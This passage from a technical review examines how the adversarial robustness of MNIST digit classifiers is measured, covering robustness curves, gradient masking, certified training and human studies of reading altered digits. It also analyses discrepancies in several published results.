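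Schott and colleagues preferred the median because it needs no threshold, but it is also a single point and can leave out just as much. Madry's network and the network with binarised input share a median of 0.34, yet attacks of size 0.3 leave 88% of the first network's answers unchanged and 64% of the second's. A user who expected attacks no larger than 0.3 would have good reason to choose Madry's network, but could not tell this from the medians.

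The alternative is to report the whole robustness curve:

ρ(ε) = share of test images whose smallest successful change is larger than ε

The accuracy table for the undefended network gives seven points on the curve of accuracy against perturbation size for each attack. Accuracy at 0.3 is a single point on that curve, and the median adversarial distance is the perturbation size at which accuracy is one half. The area under the curve is the average distance to an error, about 0.13 for the PGD column.

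In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue for whole curves using 30 defended photograph classifiers, 20 trained on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet. When they varied the budget, 17 of the CIFAR-10 classifiers moved at least five places in the L2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet classifiers moved at least two places in the L∞ ranking. The L∞ evidence is less clear than it first appears, because they also report that only one pair of L∞ curves crosses above the standard budget. Much of the reordering may happen at smaller budgets.

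They tested no digit classifiers, but the 2018 results give a clear example of the same problem on MNIST. Adversarial training makes such crossings likely there, because an accuracy curve that drops sharply just past a perturbation size of 0.3 will cross any gentler curve that is lower at 0.3 and higher at 0.4.

Scionis and colleagues would rank classifiers by the area under the curve, divided by the area for an imaginary best classifier. For each image, they find the smallest change that fools each real classifier, then assign the largest of these values to the imaginary one. The score therefore depends on which classifiers are compared. Another drawback for digits is that the area includes every budget up to the one at which the imaginary classifier fails completely. Unless someone decided beforehand where the curve should stop, a classifier would gain credit for keeping the original label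 at budgets where people might see another digit or none.

### Weak attacks make classifiers look robust

An attack can fail even when a change that would fool the classifier exists. The smallest successful change found is therefore an upper bound on the smallest change that would work, and a measured robustness curve can overstate the classifier's robustness but never understate it.

Madry's network shows how much an attack can overestimate the perturbation needed to make a classifier fail. Madry and colleagues reported a median L2 distance above 5. Schott and colleagues tested the same network with the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's answers and not its gradients, and found a median of 1.4. Turning 25 pixels from black to white is an L2 change of 5, while turning two is a change of about 1.4.

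Several of the gradient attacks that Schott and colleagues tried on this network did badly. DeepFool needed a median L2 change of 9.0, while random Gaussian noise needed only 5.4. The one-step L2 attack never fooled the network on as many as half of the digits, however large the change. An attack that uses the network's gradients should easily beat random noise, so these results suggest that the gradients are misleading, a problem called gradient masking. For example, if a network effectively rounds its input, a slight change to a pixel would leave the scores unchanged and the gradient at zero, even though a larger change could flip the answer.

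Testing a classifier with fewer attacks raises the risk of overestimating the perturbation needed to make it fail. In the 2018 study, no single attack was the best against every classifier, and the combined result was often lower than any one attack's. For Binary ABS in L2, the median perturbation was 1.4 for the best individual attack and 1.3 for all of them together.

A defence can also look effective because the attacker didn't know about it. *Evasion Attacks* took the images that PGD had made at a budget of 0.15 and reduced them to 16 brightness levels before the network classified them, which raised accuracy from 32.47% to 46.56%. But PGD had made those images by attacking the network without this step, and an attacker who expected the rounding could look for changes that survive it. The paper presents the defence only as an illustration and doesn't claim that it protects strongly.

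Ismalej and colleagues ran into a related difficulty when they compared small networks trained against different one-step attacks, because a network's apparent robustness depended on the attack used to test it. Networks trained against the L∞ attack that scales the slopes instead of taking their signs lost the least accuracy when tested on that same attack. Under FGSM at the largest budget, however, they lost 72 percentage points, compared with 86 for an undefended network and 33 for a network trained against FGSM.

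The first result looked good because the group had passed a much easier test. At the same ε, the undefended network lost 23 points under FGSM but only 5 to 6 under the scaled attack. Two robustness figures for "L∞, ε = 0.1" may not be comparable unless both name the attack.

The ABS figures deserve some of the same suspicion. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the gradient of ABS in the usual way, and that this may have given it an unfair advantage. They designed an attack for it that moves the image step by step towards the model's version of a rival digit. They also calculated an L2 size below which no attack should succeed. It averages 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS. The ABS average is far below the median of 2.3 that the attacks found, though comparing a mean with a median is rough. The calculation assumes that a numerical search has found the best match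 for each digit.

### Proving that no attack can succeed

Certification replaces the search for a harmful change with a proof that none exists. A program called a verifier takes one image, a budget and a network, and tries to show that the correct digit keeps the highest score for every possible change within the budget. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which it succeeds. The true robust accuracy lies between two measurable numbers:

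certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attacks tried

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes layer by layer. The method starts with a range of brightness for each pixel. At a budget of 0.3, a background pixel can range from 0 to 0.3 and a solid ink pixel from 0.7 to 1. If a unit in the first layer subtracts the background pixel from the ink pixel, its output must be between 0.4 and 1, whatever the attacker does.

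For a general unit with weights wi, where input i has midpoint ci and can move by ri either way, the output range is

Σ wi ci + b ± Σ |wi| ri

with b a constant. Many networks then set negative values to zero, so the method does the same to both ends of the range. It passes the ranges on to the next layer and eventually obtains a range for each of the ten scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct digit is above the highest possible score for every other digit, the image is certified.

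Interval arithmetic usually gives ranges that are too wide. If two units both copy a pixel that lies between 0 and 0.3, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as if they could vary separately and returns a range from −0.3 to 0.3. This excess width builds up through the layers, so the method may fail to certify an image even when no attack could change its classification.

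More exact verifiers split the problem into smaller cases and bound each one tightly. Given unlimited time, they would settle every image, but the general problem is NP-hard, so in practice the time needed can grow exponentially with network size. Testers therefore set a time limit and count an unsettled image as not certified.

Certified training produces networks that verifiers can check. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst image that an attack has found, which underestimates the true worst-case loss. Certified training instead lowers the loss for the worst scores that the intervals allow, which overestimates it. Oddly, training with these crude intervals produces better networks than training with tighter bounds. One explanation in the literature is that tighter bounds change more abruptly as the weights change, which makes them harder to optimise.

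Tramèr and colleagues discuss a 2019 network by Zhang and colleagues that has a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at a large L∞ budget of 0.4. No attack within that budget can reduce its accuracy below 87%. The proof covers only whether the network's output matches the dataset's label, not which digit a person would see in the altered image.

### MNIST results in 2026

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, combine the two kinds of training. They first train a "teacher" network adversarially. They then train a "student" network of the same design on a weighted sum of the interval loss and a second loss, which is small when the student's answers on attacked digits match the teacher's answers on the clean ones. They test both networks with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, and with a verifier.

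| Network | Budget ε (L∞) | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.1 | 99.47% | 98.97% | about 0% |
| Student | 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| Teacher | 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| Student | 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |

The teacher's verified accuracy is zero because the verifier settled none of the first ten images, despite spending up to 1,000 seconds on each, and the researchers stopped there. This doesn't mean that attacks defeat the teacher. Its 93.83% robust accuracy is based only on AutoAttack, and a better attack might lower it. For the student, the true robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.3 must lie between 93.98% and 94.64%, which leaves 66 of the 10,000 test images undecided, compared with two at 0.1.

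Other certified-training methods reach almost the same certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues list five competing methods at a perturbation of 0.3, with certified accuracies from 93.40% to 93.95%. Kaulen and colleagues used an automatic search to tune plain interval training, the oldest of these methods, and reached 94.00%, with 98.52% on clean digits. That is two more certified images than the more elaborate student network achieved. Kaulen and colleagues allowed the verifier only 300 seconds per image and think a longer limit might have raised their figures.

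Kaulen and colleagues conclude that "a performance barrier has likely been reached" on this benchmark, at least for interval-based training. The near-ties support this conclusion, as does the small loss of clean accuracy. Another of their networks, trained by a different method, classifies 98.77% of clean digits correctly and still has a certified accuracy of 93.43%. They also warn against reading much into small improvements, and they found on CIFAR-10 that tuning a network's settings on the test images inflates the results.

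Defences against perturbations of up to 0.3 have still improved considerably. The undefended network in *Evasion Attacks* classifies only 0.41% of digits correctly at this limit. Madry's network kept 88% accuracy under attacks in 2018, and there are now networks proven to classify about 94% of digits correctly.

The evidence for perturbations of 0.4 is older. Melis and colleagues tested MNIST at 0.1 and 0.3 to match earlier work, and Kaulen and colleagues tested it at 0.3. The best results for 0.4 in this report are the 90% accuracy under PGD that Tramèr and colleagues obtained in 2020 and the 87% certified accuracy from 2019. The certified network's median adversarial distance must be greater than 0.4, at least five times the 0.08 that Schott and colleagues measured for an ordinary network.

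## How well do people read digits that were altered to fool a machine?

Gradient attacks are calculated without regard to human readers, so only an experiment can show whether people can still read the altered digits. Two teams have tested this on MNIST, each with several hundred online participants. People read most of the attacked digits correctly, including digits altered far more than needed to fool an ordinary classifier. They made more mistakes than on unaltered digits, and how many more depended on the attack.

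### Digits with white specks

Papernot and colleagues tested their own saliency-map attack (JSMA), which turns selected pixels fully white. They recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one.

As a baseline, 74 people looked at 222 unaltered digits. They took 97.4% to be digits and named 95.3% correctly. With so few readings, the 95.3% could easily be off by three percentage points. Some of the errors were probably careless, since Tramèr and colleagues' evaluators almost always agreed on unaltered digits. For altered digits, the drop from this baseline is therefore more informative than the raw score.

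Another 184 people read 1,707 digits with varying numbers of whitened pixels. They named 90% of the digits correctly when the attack had changed less than about 14.29% of the image, and 71% when it had changed more.

The 14.29% figure may reflect a setting of the attack rather than a threshold in human vision. It equals 112 of the 784 pixels, the most that the attack could change in the main experiment. Papernot and colleagues presumably made the more heavily altered digits by raising that limit. Two averages, one on each side of 112 pixels, can't show whether accuracy falls suddenly there or declines gradually. The digits on the two sides also differ in how hard they were to push into another class, because JSMA stops as soon as the network outputs the target class, so the hardest digits end up with the most changed pixels.

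People could answer "not a digit", so the results roughly separate the images they couldn't read from those they mistook for another digit. If the accuracy figures are shares of all the images shown, people answered "not a digit" for 2.6% of the unaltered images and misread another 2.1%. With specks on up to 112 pixels, each figure rose to about 5%. So the specks made some digits unrecognisable and about as many look like a different digit.

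In the last part of the study, 203 people read 5,355 digits in which the attack had changed each selected pixel by anything from a full step darker to a full step brighter. They named 95% correctly, but that average includes many attacks weaker than standard JSMA, which always takes the full step. At full strength, they named 90% correctly after brightening and 90.5% after darkening. For steps of up to 0.7 in either direction, people did about as well as on unaltered digits. Smaller steps require the attack to change more pixels, so people seem to read digits with many grey marks more accurately than digits with fewer white ones.

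The three groups add up to 461 people rather than 349, so some people presumably took part more than once. Papernot and colleagues say they showed each person three images, but 184 people would then have seen only 552 images, not 1,707. The number of images in every group is a multiple of three, which would fit people completing several batches. A few workers may have supplied many of the readings, which would make the averages less certain than one would expect from the totals.

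### Digits under a grey haze

Harding, Rajivan and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, compared the specks left by JSMA with the haze left by FGSM. They tested each attack in a separate experiment with 300 people from Mechanical Turk. Everyone completed 210 trials without a time limit and could earn a bonus for good performance. In a third of the trials, the person saw one image and reported the digit. In the rest, the person saw two images and either judged whether they showed the same digit or rated their similarity from 0 to 10.

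| Attack | Unaltered digits read correctly | Attacked digits read correctly | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 96.8% | 94.2% | 2.6 points |
| FGSM | 97.8% | 82.7% | 15.1 points |

Each row is based on about 21,000 readings, so sampling error can't explain the drop under FGSM. The paper's overall accuracy of 90.2% for the FGSM experiment overstates how well people read the attacked digits, because it averages them with unaltered ones. Harding and colleagues chose only successful attacks, so the network had misclassified every attacked digit, but people correctly read about five in six of even the hazy ones.

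The digits were also altered more heavily than usual for each attack. For each combination of original digit and wrong answer, the team picked the images with the largest L1 distance, or total pixel change. In the JSMA experiment, this distance averaged 54 and ranged from 14 to 100. Whitening one black pixel adds 1, so the average digit had at least 54 altered pixels, compared with about 32 for a typical successful attack. Sharif and colleagues found that people correctly read 97% of their JSMA digits, which had about 38 altered pixels.

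In Papernot and colleagues' study, people correctly classified 95.3% of unaltered digits and 90% of full-strength JSMA digits. Harding and colleagues mistakenly cite 95.3% as the figure for adversarial digits and present their own JSMA result as agreeing with the earlier study. Their participants actually read attacked digits somewhat better than Papernot and colleagues' did. The bonus may have made people more careful. Harding and colleagues' participants also had to name a digit and would sometimes have guessed right, whereas Papernot and colleagues' participants could reject an image as not a digit.

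JSMA aims for a particular wrong digit, while FGSM aims only for an error. Harding and colleagues conclude from the gap between 94.2% and 82.7% that untargeted attacks interfere more with human reading than targeted ones. However, their FGSM digits also changed about five times as much in L1 as the JSMA digits, and the changes covered the whole image. They acknowledge that the size or pattern of the change may be responsible. Isolating the effect of targeting would require comparing targeted and untargeted versions of one attack at the same budget.

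### The budget behind the haze

Harding and colleagues report L1 distances for the FGSM digits but not the L∞ budgets, which are what robustness tests use. The distances make it possible to infer them. If FGSM moves all 784 pixels by ε, the L1 distance is 784ε:

| L1 distance in the FGSM experiment | Implied budget ε (L∞) |
|---|---|
| Smallest, 78.4 | 0.1 |
| Mean, 296.1 | 0.378 |
| Largest, 313.6 | 0.4 |

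If every pixel moved by the full ε and the result was not clipped to the range from 0 to 1, the smallest and largest distances correspond to round values of ε. That would be a strange coincidence if the assumption were wrong. With clipping, Ismalej and colleagues measured L1 distances of only about 450 times ε. At that ratio, a clipped attack with an ε of 0.4 would have a distance near 180, and reaching 313.6 would take an ε of about 0.7.

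If the budgets are right, nearly all the digits had an ε at or close to 0.4, and their pixel values ranged from −0.4 to 1.4, beyond the 0 to 1 that a screen can show. Display software can clip the values at 0 and 1, which gives a brightened background pixel a brightness of 0.4 and a faded ink pixel 0.6. Or it can rescale the whole range to fit between 0 and 1, which gives 0.44 and 0.56. Harding and colleagues don't mention clipping or rescaling, so the contrast that people saw is uncertain.

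Rounding each displayed pixel to black or white would still recover the solid ink and the empty background, but people misread about 17% of these digits. So even if pixels are nearly binary, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, that doesn't guarantee that people can recover the strokes.

Classifiers without a defence fail at much smaller perturbations than people do. FGSM fooled two such networks on half of the digits at budgets of 0.10 to 0.17, and the average budget in the human experiment was two to four times as large. At 0.30, which is still below that average, the network in *Evasion Attacks* classified only 1.72% of the digits correctly.

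This comparison uses different sets of images. Harding and colleagues attacked their own network and showed people only images that had fooled it. The accuracy figures for the other networks include both successful and unsuccessful attacks. But the gap between 82.7% and 1.72% is far too large for this difference to matter much.

### Noticing a change without misreading the digit

Papernot and colleagues' reading scores can't establish their conclusion that people "cannot perceive the perturbation". Harding and colleagues tested perception more directly by asking people to rate how similar a JSMA digit was to its original. On a scale from 0 to 10, ratings fell by 0.021 for each unit of L1 distance, so a digit with a distance of 100 would score about 1.8 points lower than one with a distance of 14. The reported statistics imply that distance accounted for about half the variation in ratings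 across the 90 pairs of images.

Over the same range, distance had no significant effect on how accurately people named the digits, even though they saw the specks and judged their amount quite consistently. Papernot and colleagues' 71% suggests that accuracy does eventually fall as distance increases. Harding and colleagues' range of 14 to 100 lies entirely below the level where Papernot and colleagues found that lower score.

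People did better when they could see the original digit. In the same-or-different task, they saw an FGSM digit beside its unaltered version and correctly judged the two to be the same digit 95.0% of the time (97.9% for JSMA). When they saw FGSM digits alone, they named only 82.7% of them correctly.

Guessing accounts for part of this difference. A person who can't read the digit at all has one chance in two of being right when choosing between "same" and "different", but only about one in ten when naming it. If every error came from a failed guess, people would have been unable to match about 10% of the hazy digits and unable to name about 19%. Matching is still easier after this correction, which suggests that enough of the stroke survives for people to find it when they know what to look for. Naming is the fairer test for comparing people with machines, because a classifier isn't given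 the original.

Some people did consistently worse than others. In the FGSM experiment, participants' accuracy at naming digits correlated at 0.84 with their accuracy in the same-or-different task. In the JSMA experiment the correlation was 0.51. According to the paper's discussion, such correlations account for no more than 25% of the variance. That is about right for 0.51, but a correlation of 0.84 accounts for about 70%. Much of the error under haze must therefore have come from a subset of people who had trouble in both tasks. Differences in eyesight, screen contrast or effort could explain this. The average of 82.7% may combine many people who read nearly every hazy digit with some who misread a large share.

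### Does the machine's wrong answer show through?

When an attack makes a network classify a 4 as a 7, people who misread the image might also tend to see a 7. The attack would then be making the image more like a real 7, as well as fooling the network. Harding and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence on this, because they also paired each attacked digit with an unaltered example of the digit the network mistook it for. People judged that the two showed the same digit on only 0.3% of the JSMA trials and 5.2% of the FGSM trials.

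People therefore almost never read the JSMA digits as the network did. The 5.2% for FGSM could include some people who did read the digit that way, but people who couldn't read the hazy digit would also have sometimes guessed "same". People rated the hazy digits as more similar to the network's answer than the JSMA digits were. The study has no pairs with a third, unrelated digit, so this might only mean that haze makes a digit look a little more like any other digit.

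Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess a machine's wrong answer rather than read the digit. They told participants that the machine names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers. In their fifth experiment, each participant saw 100 of Papernot and colleagues' attacked digits, one at a time, and guessed which digit the machine had reported. The choices excluded the original digit, so a random guess among the remaining nine would be right 11.1% of the time.

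Zhou and Firestone recruited 200 people and analysed the answers of 164, after excluding those who did not finish or clicked through too quickly. Of these participants, 89% matched the machine's answers more often than the 11.1% expected by chance, and 73% of the images were matched at above-chance rates. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can anticipate the machine's mistakes even when an image plainly shows something else. They noted that this was easier in their experiment than it would be with other attacks, because up to 14% of the pixels had changed and the changes often covered important parts of the image.

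The two percentages are shares of people and images, not of answers, so they make the agreement sound stronger than it was. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found an average agreement rate of 16%. The average participant matched the machine on 16 of every 100 digits, about five more than guessing would produce.

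Both results can be correct. A participant counted as above chance with 12 or more matches out of 100, and someone guessing at random has about a 43% chance of getting that many. If instead every participant had a 16% chance of matching the machine on each digit, about 89% of them would reach 12. Both calculations treat a person's answers as independent. So a weak tendency shared by nearly everyone would produce what Zhou and Firestone observed.

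*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a blog post that uses the same data, looks at what people chose when their answer differed from the machine's. The most common choice was 8, almost regardless of what the machine had reported. This is understandable when someone has to explain extra white marks on a digit, because an 8 contains most of the strokes in other digits.

Participants' preference for answering 8 helps to explain why their agreement with the machine was so low, but it can't by itself raise the average to 16%. If each wrong answer appears equally often, as it does when an attack turns every digit into every other digit, someone who always answers 8 will match the machine about as often as a random guesser. The post therefore goes too far in concluding that participants "classified everything as an 8" and that the agreement is an artefact.

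The post also reports that only 15.1% of participants were reliably above chance. Its code uses a 99% confidence interval for this experiment, so a person needed at least 21 matches to count as above chance. If everyone had a 16% chance of a match on each digit, about 11% would reach 21. The 15.1% is therefore close to what a small shared tendency would produce, perhaps with a few participants who were better at the task.

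The journal eLife published the reviewers' comments alongside Dujmović and colleagues' article and named Firestone as one of the reviewers. In one set of comments, evidently Firestone's, the reviewer defends the original analysis by comparing it to a diet trial, which can measure how much weight the group lost on average or how many people lost any weight. If 95% of dieters lose weight, nobody can say that the diet is totally ineffective, even if the typical loss is small. The reviewer argues that Zhou and Firestone needed only the second type of evidence, because they wanted to refute a claim that certain adversarial images were "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

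Dujmović and colleagues accept in the final article that counting people is reasonable for testing whether agreement exceeds chance, but they object to using the count to measure how much agreement there is. The two sides therefore differ little on the numbers. The defence also applies less well to the digits than to the rest of the study, because the quoted claim was about synthetic patterns that show no familiar object, and nobody had said that an altered 4 was unrecognisable.

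The low average matters more for legibility. Participants named the machine's answer only 16% of the time, even though they had been told to set aside the digit they saw, which suggests that people see the machine's answer in the image only faintly, if at all.

Dujmović and colleagues also tested images that contain no original digit. Other researchers had made these with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps altering a pattern until a network trained on MNIST confidently classifies it as a chosen digit. The team analysed the choices of 198 people, who picked from all ten digits. People agreed with the network slightly more often than the 10% expected from guessing when the patterns had regular shapes, but did no better than guessing when the patterns looked like static.

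*Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (2019), an earlier conference paper by the same three researchers, reported agreement ranging from 4.55% to 35.86% across MNIST patterns, although the network's confidence was above 99% for all of them. A network can therefore classify a pattern as a 3 with almost complete confidence when most people see no 3 in it. Papernot and colleagues could make out some of the digits that JSMA produced from a black image, but they knew which digit to expect.

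Zhou and Firestone conjecture that people will see a resemblance to the wrong class when the noise is visible and the altered image also fools other accurate classifiers. Dujmović and colleagues tested a version of this with patterns that at least nine out of ten photograph classifiers placed in the same class. People chose from four labels, so chance agreement was 25%. They agreed with the networks well above that level when the other three labels were random, but slightly less often than chance when those labels also fitted visible features of the pattern. Agreement on the digits could also depend on the options, since every participant chose from a short list that excluded the most obvious answer.

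Dujmović and colleagues describe an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues in which people saw natural photographs for about 70 milliseconds each, and adversarial changes lowered their accuracy by less than ten percentage points. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* also used brief exposures and a forced choice between two classes. It found that people chose the class the attacker was targeting more often when the perturbation was upright than when the same perturbation was flipped upside down.

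### The missing curve for human readers

No published study seems to have measured how accurately people read digits as the budget of a PGD attack rises in small steps, though such measurements are routine for classifiers. For an L∞ attack, Harding and colleagues' experiment gives only two points: people read 97.8% of digits correctly with no attack and 82.7% at an average budget of about 0.378.

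Those two points don't show how human accuracy falls between them, and there is no reason to expect a straight line. A straight line would put accuracy at about 86% for a budget of 0.3, the usual one in MNIST tests. But people may read almost perfectly until the strokes have lost most of their contrast and then get rapidly worse, in which case accuracy at 0.3 would be well above 86%.

They also come from FGSM, and PGD images look different at the same budget. PGD's more varied background greys should make the digit easier to read, but any changes concentrated near the strokes would make it harder. Nobody can tell from the existing data which effect is larger.

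Some experiments, such as the survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, have varied the strength of an attack in steps to find out when people notice it, rather than when they stop recognising the image. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), people controlled the strength themselves. They started from a photograph, moved step by step in a direction that FGSM or PGD had found, and submitted the image when it first looked different from the original.

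This method could be adapted to reading, but the experiment would have to run in the opposite direction, from a heavily altered image towards the original, and record when the person first names the digit correctly. A person who starts from the clean digit already knows the answer, and would probably keep seeing it long after it became unrecognisable to someone who had not seen the original.

A simpler design would show each person a digit at a single budget and ask what it is, with a "cannot tell" option. When accuracy is near 80%, about 700 independent readings would measure it to within three percentage points. Ten budgets would take 7,000 readings, a third as many as Harding and colleagues collected in one experiment.

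## How small a change makes people read a different digit?

The attacks in the studies above were designed to fool a network, and any effect on human readers was incidental. Changing 25 to 35 of the 784 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit if the changes are chosen for that purpose. The saliency-map attack (JSMA) typically changes at least as many pixels but leaves nearly every digit legible.

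### Editing digits by hand

Sharif and colleagues' comparison of JSMA digits with hand-edited ones is especially close because both sets came from the same 75 test digits. Madry's adversarially trained network classified all 75 correctly before any alteration. JSMA, limited to changing 15% of the pixels, made the network misclassify 68 of them and changed 38 pixels on average. A team member made the other set in a photo editor, checking the network's classifications along the way and trying to change as few pixels as possible. These edits changed 35 pixels on average.

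The study had 201 participants: 73 saw the unaltered digits, 59 saw the JSMA digits and 69 saw the hand-edited ones. Each person labelled 25 images. Accuracy was 95% on the unaltered digits and 97% on the JSMA digits, which was not a significant difference. Accuracy on the hand-edited digits was 3%. About 23 people labelled each hand-edited image, and their most common answer was never the original digit.

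The average of 35 pixels may overstate what it takes to mislead people. The editor also had to make the network misclassify the digit, so sometimes had to keep editing after it already looked like a different digit to people. Edit sizes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19 pixels, so some digits probably needed fewer than 20.

The human limit requires readers to agree on one new digit. Sharif and colleagues did not publish how often readers agreed, but they probably did, because their confidence was high.

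The same team ran two more studies, each with 99 participants, using small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 instead of digits. They compared two sets of attacked photographs at the same distance from the originals, one made to keep the structure of the picture and the other to disrupt it. People correctly named 89% of the first set and 57% of the second at an L2 distance of 6, and 79% and 36% at an L∞ distance of 0.1. Their confidence was only about 3 out of 5 for both disrupted sets, which suggests that the pictures had become unreadable more than that they looked like something else. Creating a convincing new object takes more than disrupting the old one, and the person editing the digits could aim directly for a new digit.

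Sharif and colleagues stress that their results concern what a limit on perturbation size permits. Published attacks can stay within the same limit and still produce legible images, as the JSMA digits in the same study did.

### Turning an 8 into a 3 automatically

Editing by hand is slow, so Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program to do it. The program uses the training set, which contains thousands of examples of each of the other digits. One of these may nearly match the starting image once the program tilts or moves that example slightly.

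Suppose the starting image x is an 8. The program takes the training digits that are not 8s, leaving out the 20% that are least typical of their class. It rotates them by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to six pixels, slants them by up to 20% and resizes them by up to 50%. Changes this small should not affect which digit a person sees. The program then picks the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels:

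x′ = the image t(z) that minimises ‖t(z) − x‖0

Here z is a training digit with a different label and t is one of the allowed transformations. In Tramèr and colleagues' illustrated example, x′ is a 3.

Replacing the 8 with this 3 would change the digit, but it would also change many pixels that don't affect which digit people see, for example because the two writers may have ended their strokes in different places. The program therefore marks every pixel where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range and groups the marked pixels into clusters, each covering one region.

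It then builds a candidate from every combination of clusters, taking the 3's pixels inside the chosen clusters and the 8's pixels everywhere else. The example has three clusters and so eight combinations, including one that changes nothing. Tramèr and colleagues show three of the candidates. One fails to become a 3, and another becomes a 3 but has unnecessary ink at the bottom. The best candidate becomes a 3 by changing only one cluster. That cluster is presumably on the left, because an 8 differs from a 3 mainly in the ink that closes its two loops there.

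Because checking every candidate by eye would take too long, Tramèr and colleagues used a generative network, trained to produce images of each digit, to estimate how likely each candidate was as an example of its new class. Trimming the change this way halved the number of altered pixels on average.

The program's labels can still differ from what people see. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) used the same algorithm in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* and asked ten people to label 500 of its images. They concluded that the algorithm does not determine the labels correctly, so they used the most common human answer for each image instead. A high score from the generative network makes an image worth showing to people, but only their answers can establish that the digit has changed.

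The L∞ version is simpler. An L∞ budget gives each pixel its own allowance, so leaving one pixel alone saves nothing for the others and there is no reason to look for clusters. The program aligns a training digit as before, but it chooses the new digit from pairs that had given convincing results. It always matches a 1 with a 7 or a 4, for example. It then moves every pixel towards the target by at most ε. With ti for the brightness of pixel i in the target, the new value is

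xi + min(ε, max(−ε, ti − xi))

At a budget of 0.3, a black pixel where the target digit has solid ink rises to 0.3, and a solid-ink pixel where the target is black falls to 0.7. The result looks like a double exposure, with the old digit's strokes still brighter than the new ones. At a budget of 0.4, the new strokes reach 0.4 and the old ones fall to 0.6, so the old strokes are only slightly brighter.

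### How often people saw a new digit

Tramèr and colleagues made 100 images with each version of the program. One author also altered 50 random test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. The 40 evaluators then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as a success if it changed the image's human label under the 70% rule.

| Budget | Method | Images | Success rate |
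|---|---|---|---|
| L0, average of 25.9 pixels | Program | 100 | 55% |
| L∞, 0.3 | Program | 100 | 21% |
| L∞, 0.3 | By hand | 50 | 26% |
| L∞, 0.4 | Program | 100 | 37% |
| L∞, 0.4 | By hand | 50 | 88% |

The average of 25.9 pixels covers the successful L0 images only, and their median was 25. That is about 3% of the image.

Almost the same L∞ budget can leave most digits readable or turn most of them into other digits. At a budget of 0.4, people saw a new digit in 88% of the hand-edited images. At an inferred average budget of about 0.378, Harding and colleagues' participants still read 82.7% of FGSM digits correctly. The two studies used different digits and different readers, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

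The hand edits showed no clear advantage over the program at 0.3, given how few images there were, but did far better at 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues don't explain why. One possibility is that a person can hide an old stroke by both fading it and brightening the background next to it, which the program cannot do. This leaves the old stroke with a contrast of 1 − 2ε, the same as with FGSM, while a new stroke on a black background has a contrast of ε. At 0.3, the old stroke would have a contrast of 0.4 and the new one 0.3. At 0.4, the old stroke would have 0.2 and the new one 0.4, so the new digit would stand out more.

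The program only moves pixels towards the target, so it never brightens background that is black in both images. The old strokes therefore keep a contrast of 0.6 against black background even at a budget of 0.4. This would explain the jump in the hand-edited results and the program's slower improvement, but nobody has checked whether the editor worked this way.

### A discrepancy in the counts

Tramèr and colleagues published L0 results that add up to 107 images, although there were only 100. They report that at least 70% of readers agreed on a new digit for 55 images and on the original digit for 34, and that readers reached no such agreement on 18.

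*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier paper by the same five researchers, describes the same attack. Its text reports that people read 48 images as a new digit, read 34 as the original and did not agree on 18. These counts add up to 100, but the paper's table also lists a success rate of 55%.

For part of their analysis, the researchers took the most common answer for each image, and this looser rule may explain the extra seven images. If the most common answer was a new digit for seven of the 18 undecided images, the number of successes would rise from 48 to 55.

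The results at an L∞ budget of 0.3 fit the same explanation. According to the earlier paper's text, people agreed on a new digit for 14 images and on the original for 74, leaving 12 undecided. The paper's table lists a success rate of 21%, again seven points higher than the figure in the text. Neither paper confirms this explanation, but the success rates under the 70% rule may well be 48% and 14% instead of 55% and 21%. The later paper does state that the 88% for hand edits at 0.4 meets the 70% threshold.

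The undecided images matter too, because people no longer agreed on the original digit in them. If the earlier counts are right, people stopped agreeing on the original digit in 66 of the 100 L0 images, and agreed on a different digit in 48 of those. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, the corresponding counts were 26 and 14. Attempts to turn one digit into another quite often produce an image that people don't agree on.

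The label of any single image also rests on few answers. Forty people reading 50 altered digits each gives 2,000 readings. If one study covered all 400 images in the table, each image had only about five readers, and at least four of them had to agree. Suppose 60% of people in general would see the new digit, which is below the threshold. Four or more out of five readers would still see it about a third of the time. Such errors can go in either direction, so they affect the overall rates less than the individual labels. (The earlier paper describes 40 evaluators but only 200 altered images, which would give about ten readers each.)

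### Which digits are close together

If a stroke is about three pixels wide, 25 pixels make a line roughly eight pixels long. In a digit at most 20 pixels high, this is enough for a short bar or for closing a gap. Some pairs of digits differ by little more than that:

- A 1 becomes a 7 when a bar extends from its top.
- An open-topped 4 becomes a 9 when a line joins its two upper ends.
- A 3 becomes an 8 when ink closes its two curves on the left, and the 8 becomes a 3 again when that ink disappears.

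The size of the change needed depends as much on the handwriting as on the pair of digits. A 4 whose upper ends nearly touch needs only a few pixels to become a 9, while a 4 with a wide gap at the top needs a much longer line. A 7 with a short bar is closer to a 1 than a 7 with a long bar is.

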